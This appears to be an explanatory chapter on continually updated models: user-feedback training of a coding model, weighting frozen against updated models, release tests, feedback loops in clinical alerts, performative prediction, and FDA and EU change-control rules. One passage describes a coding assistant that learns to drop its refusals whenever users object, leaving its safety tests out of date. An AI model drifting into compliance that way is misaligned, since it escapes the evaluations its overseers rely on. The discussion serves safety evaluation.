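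In a randomised test with users, the updated Composer 1.5 increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. It also responded 10.3% faster, and that alone may have improved users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the version used for comparison, and they did not test different update intervals. The results are evidence that training on users' reactions helped, but not that a five-hour cycle was better than a weekly one.

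A clearer test would freeze one checkpoint for some users and keep updating it for others. To separate the effect of drift from that of extra training, a third group could use a copy that receives the same number of updates, but only on data from before the freeze.

The best update interval for Composer may also get longer. Most users now react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user checks the result. Feedback would then arrive later and less often, although each reaction would apply to a finished task instead of a single edit.

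## Using the frozen model as a safeguard

An operator who updates a model can keep running the released version alongside the updated one. They can blend the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the model with the lower past loss, or release an updated version only after it outperforms the released one in a test. Both safeguards limit the damage from bad updates, but only if the predictions don't change the outcomes used to score them.

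### Weighting two models by past loss

The simplest rule is to use whichever model has had the lower total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which this rule fails. Suppose one model's losses are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After the first prediction, the model with the lower total always has a loss of 1 on the next one. Over 10,000 predictions, the rule's total loss is about 10,000, while either model alone would have a total of about 5,000. Real losses rarely alternate so neatly, but a selector of this kind also did badly in the audit of forecasts with late labels.

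Exponential weighting shifts gradually between the models. Each model's weight is proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and η sets how quickly the weights respond. With η = 0.0236, a model whose total loss is 20 units lower than the other's gets 62% of the weight, and one whose loss is 100 units lower gets 91%. For a numerical forecast, the operator averages the two forecasts using these weights. For a yes-or-no decision, the operator can choose one model at random, using the weights as probabilities, and follow it.

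If all losses are between 0 and 1, the regret against the best of K models after T predictions is at most

ln K/η + ηT/8

The first term is large if the weights change too slowly, and the second if they change too much after a single loss. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln K/T), where it equals √(T ln K/2). For two models and 10,000 predictions, this is 59, or 0.006 per prediction. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, so it needs no assumptions about drift. If the updated model collapses and its total loss is 6,000, while the frozen model's is 2,000, the blend's expected total loss is at most 2,059.

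The bound is less useful when the models perform similarly. If the updated model is better by 0.003 on every prediction, its total advantage is only 30, so a regret of 59 would leave the blend worse than the frozen model. The actual regret in this case would be about 12, so the blend would keep about three fifths of the gain.

The best η depends on the number of predictions, and the bound depends on the range of the losses. An operator may know neither, and squared errors have no natural upper limit. De Rooij and colleagues' AdaHedge method sets η from the losses observed so far, so it needs neither number in advance.

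### Late labels and a changing best model

If the label for each prediction becomes usable 100 predictions later, the operator can run 100 copies of the weighting rule in rotation. The first copy handles predictions 1, 101, 201 and so on, the second handles 2, 102, 202 and so on, and each copy receives the label for its previous prediction by the time its next turn comes. All the copies use the same two models, so they add only 100 pairs of weights.

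Each copy makes 100 predictions and has a regret of at most 5.9. Their total regret is at most 589, or 0.059 per prediction, which is ten times the bound without the delay. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends this method to varying delays by starting a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting for labels.

No method can do substantially better in the worst case, in which the losses change only once every 100 predictions. The evidence then arrives just after the situation it describes has ended. Delay does much less harm if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Old evidence about which model is better then remains valid, so delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

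Exponential weighting also responds slowly when the model that was worse becomes the better one. Suppose the updated model is better by 0.1 per prediction for 5,000 predictions, and then the frozen model is better by the same amount. The updated model has built up a lead of 500, so the frozen model needs another 5,000 predictions to regain half of the weight.

Fixed-share weighting solves this by returning a little weight to both models after every update. In the form that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) analyse in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, the new weight for each of two models is

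w = α/2 + (1 − α)v

where v is its weight after the exponential update and α is a small constant. No weight can fall below α/2. With α = 0.0001 and η = 0.096, the frozen model in the example keeps about 0.5% of the weight while it is worse, and regains half about 475 predictions after the change.

These settings suit a stream of 10,000 predictions in which the better model changes once. With them, regret against a comparator that switches at the right moment is at most 241, or 0.024 per prediction. With four changes and settings chosen to match, the limit is 440. The guarantee weakens as changes become more frequent because the weights have less time to recover after each one.

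### Testing a candidate before release

If running two models all the time is too expensive, or every user must have the same version, the operator can train a candidate separately and release it only if it beats the current model on recent labelled cases that neither has trained on.

Both models should predict the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help to decide which is better, so the test depends on the rest. Suppose that the candidate alone is right on 3% of cases and the current model alone on 2%. The candidate is then one percentage point more accurate, and the models differ in correctness on 5% of cases. The number of labels needed is approximately

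n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05/0.01² ≈ 3,900

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With 3,900 labels, the models differ on about 195 cases, and the candidate should be right on about 117 of them and the frozen model on about 78. If each model were instead scored on its own sample of cases, with accuracies of 90% and 91%, the test would need about 13,500 labels per model.

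A weaker test, which releases a candidate unless it is significantly worse, can let accuracy decline over a series of releases. With 3,900 labels and the same 5% disagreement, the test would miss a loss of half a point about 70% of the time. Ten such losses would add up to five points, even though each version looked about as good as the one before. Also comparing every candidate with the original frozen model would reveal the decline. The test cases should include stored examples of conditions that may return, since a candidate can do better on recent data but worse on older data.

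### Drift faster than labels

A service that receives 100 labels a day needs 39 days to collect 3,900. If the labels arrive 30 days late, the test ends more than two months after its first predictions, and by then a different model may be better.

Suppose a candidate's advantage falls steadily during the test, from three percentage points at the start to minus one at the end. Its average advantage is one point, so it has about an 80% chance of passing. If it passed, the operator would release a model that was already a point worse than the current one. A larger test would make this mistake more likely, because it would estimate the same outdated average more precisely.

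Weighting has the same problem. If the better model changes every 50 predictions and labels take 100, the weights always reflect an earlier period. The operator can instead keep the weights fixed, such as half for each model, which limits the damage from either one. They can also look for a faster signal. For example, the first few hours of a day's electricity demand are available before the full label, although learning from them can also do harm. Without such a signal, the operator has no evidence that updating is currently helping, and can justify small updates only by how the drift behaved in the past.

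### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Both safeguards assume that a prediction does not affect the outcome it predicts. Medical alerts violate this assumption because they are meant to change what happens to the patient.

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain warning sign deteriorate if nobody treats them. A hospital's model has learned this from old records and sends an alert whenever the predicted risk is above 20%. Doctors treat every patient with an alert, and the treatment works for nine out of ten of those who would otherwise deteriorate, so only 4% of patients with the warning sign now do. A model updated on the new records estimates their risk at 4% and stops sending alerts for them.

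The updated model also scores better on treated patients, with a mean squared error of 0.038 compared with 0.168 for the frozen model. The update would therefore pass a release test. Of the next 1,000 patients with the sign, about 400 would deteriorate instead of 40. Retraining on their records would bring the estimate back to 40%, and the cycle would start again.

| Model in use | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who deteriorate | Risk learned from their records |
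|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 40% | Yes | 4% | 4% |
| Retrained once | 4% | No | 40% | 40% |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 4% | 4% |

Exponential weighting does not prevent this either. With equal starting weights, the blended risk is 22%, slightly above the 20% alert threshold. If each outcome arrives before the next patient and η is 0.0236, the updated model's better scores pull the blend below the threshold after about 73 patients. The alerts then stop, more patients deteriorate, and the frozen model starts to score better, so the blend keeps crossing the threshold. About half the patients go untreated, and about 22% deteriorate.

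The regret bound holds throughout, but it compares losses only on the outcomes that occurred, not on those that would have occurred if the hospital had followed the frozen model from the start.

A better test would compare patient outcomes. The hospital could randomly assign some wards to the frozen model and others to the updated one, then count how many patients deteriorate under each. If 4% deteriorated under one model and 40% under the other, the difference would become clear within a few dozen patients. Smaller effects would need much larger trials. Before starting a trial, the hospital should check old records for signs that the proposed update would withdraw a useful treatment.

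Recording the treatment and using it as a model input can also help, since the model can then estimate the risk without treatment. But this works only if the records include similar untreated patients. If every patient with the sign gets an alert and treatment, the new records contain no information about their untreated risk. The frozen model's 40% could also become wrong, for example because routine care has improved, and the hospital would not be able to tell.

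### Evidence from clinical models

Clinical models do need updating. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from hospital records and tested them on records from the following nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before but increasingly overestimated the risk. Adjusting the predicted probabilities, as with a change in class frequencies, can often correct such a model and alters it far less than a full refit.

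Updating becomes harder once clinicians act on the predictions. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. They set a mortality model's sensitivity to 90%, so it flagged nine out of ten patients who would die. Retraining the model once, after simulated use, reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, by 9 to 39%. The loss depended on how effective they assumed treatment to be and how often clinicians followed the predictions.

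The two studies are consistent. The models in the first did not influence care, so the new outcomes were a fair guide to the new risks, whereas the outcomes in the second also reflected the model's own effects.

### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. Unlike in the hospital example, a prediction can also make its outcome more likely. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which increases the risk of default. The prediction then looks more accurate than it would have without the higher rate.

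Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using parameters θ. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced by the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ)

They prove that this process settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move in response when the model's parameters move by a distance of 1. The distribution's movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is how far probability has to be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the strong-convexity constant, called μ in the tracking bound. β limits how fast the gradient changes with either the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1.

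The hospital's all-or-nothing threshold violates the condition because a tiny change in predicted risk can change the treatment of every patient. Suppose instead that doctors treat a share kp of the patients when the predicted risk is p, capped at 100%. The share who deteriorate is then 0.4(1 − 0.9kp), which falls by 0.36k for each unit increase in p. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is 0.36k < 1, or k below about 2.8.

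With k = 1, retraining moves the predicted risk from 40% to 26%, then to 31%, 29% and 30%, before it settles at 29%. With k = 4, the predicted risk ends up alternating between 4% and 34%.

Smaller updates can let predictions settle even when full retraining does not. If each update moves the prediction only a tenth of the way towards the latest event rate, the prediction with k = 4 settles at about 16%. This advantage of continual updating comes from the small steps, not from newer data, so retraining could get the same benefit by moving only part of the way to each newly fitted model.

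Cutler and colleagues extend their tracking bounds to data that change both over time and in response to the model. Under similar conditions, small gradient steps can follow a moving stable point, with essentially the same trade-off between noise and lag as before.

### A stable point can be a bad one

At a stable point, the model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. However, it is not necessarily the best model to deploy. In the example with k = 1, the stable prediction of 29% is accurate, but treating all patients would reduce the share who deteriorate from 29% to 4%.

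A stable point can also be poor even when judged only on prediction. Perdomo and colleagues define performative risk as a model's expected loss on the data that result from its own use. They prove that, if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too sharply with the data, every stable point is within a distance proportional to ε/γ of the parameters with the lowest performative risk, but this distance may be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable point has the highest performative risk of all. In that example, this happens whenever ε is above γ/(2β), including at some values where retraining reliably converges. An operator could therefore take convergence as a sign of success while the model approached the parameters with the highest risk.

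The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, in which retraining alternates for ever, however small ε is. Deep networks do not have strongly convex losses, so operators can use the condition to understand what can go wrong with them but cannot rely on it as a test.

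### Tests of one version don't cover the next

A safety test of a frozen model remains relevant as long as the model and its use stay the same. If the model keeps updating, users will soon be using a version nobody has tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant may learn to comply whenever someone objects. Its earlier test results on refusals would then be out of date, even though no one had attacked it.

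The post discusses several remedies:

- limits on how far a model may move from the tested version before a new test
- detailed logs of what it has learned
- separate components for safety behaviour, which stay fixed
- continuous monitoring by regulators

It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. A limit on the distance between parameters would be a particularly weak safeguard, because even very small changes to the weights clearly altered the model's predictions in Saka's language-model experiments. A limit on changes in behaviour would be more useful, but it requires test cases that cover the behaviour that matters.

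Testing every version is possible if updates come in batches, as they do for Cursor's Composer model. But a full accuracy test on fresh cases every five hours, at 3,900 labels each, would take nearly 19,000 labels a day. A practical alternative is to run a short test on every version and a longer one at intervals, and to keep the last fully tested version as a replacement. Returning to that version only when a test fails would preserve more useful learning than periodic resets, but this works only if the test detects the problem.

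### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for devices that use AI, describes a plan with three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, including whether they will happen automatically or manually, and on all devices or only at particular sites.
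2. A protocol for making and testing each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. By law, the manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria generally requires a new submission. The plan is optional, and manufacturers can instead submit each significant change separately.

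At a January 2025 webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, FDA staff discussed an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to speed up detection if sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. An update that makes processing 20% faster and meets these criteria needs no new submission. Using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug would require one, because the plan does not include that change.

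The FDA's guidance makes the frozen model a formal baseline. The risk assessment compares each modified version with the device as it was before any changes, so a series of small losses in performance is less likely to go unnoticed. The guidance also allows automatic updates in principle, but recommends setting boundaries on them and limiting a manufacturer's plan to a few specific changes that it can verify. A model that only recalibrates its predicted risks within a set range would fit these limits much better than one that adjusts all its parameters in response to whatever data arrive, because the second model's changes would be hard to specify.

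The wrong update can still meet a plan's criteria if those criteria use outcomes that the device has changed. In the hospital example, the update that stopped the alerts would pass a test of predictive accuracy on recent patients. The protocol would need to specify how to estimate untreated risk, or require a comparison of patients' health under the two versions.

Other parts of the American framework are unfinished. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to complete it in fiscal year 2027. In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators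 Forum published a common set of principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and documented them for the initial assessment. An unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose can trigger a new assessment.

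For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15 of the Act also requires developers to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A bank whose interest rates affect defaults would have to consider how its decisions shape the data for the next update. The article does not prescribe a method, so the bank would still have to show that its updates reflected borrowers themselves and not just the effects of its earlier predictions.
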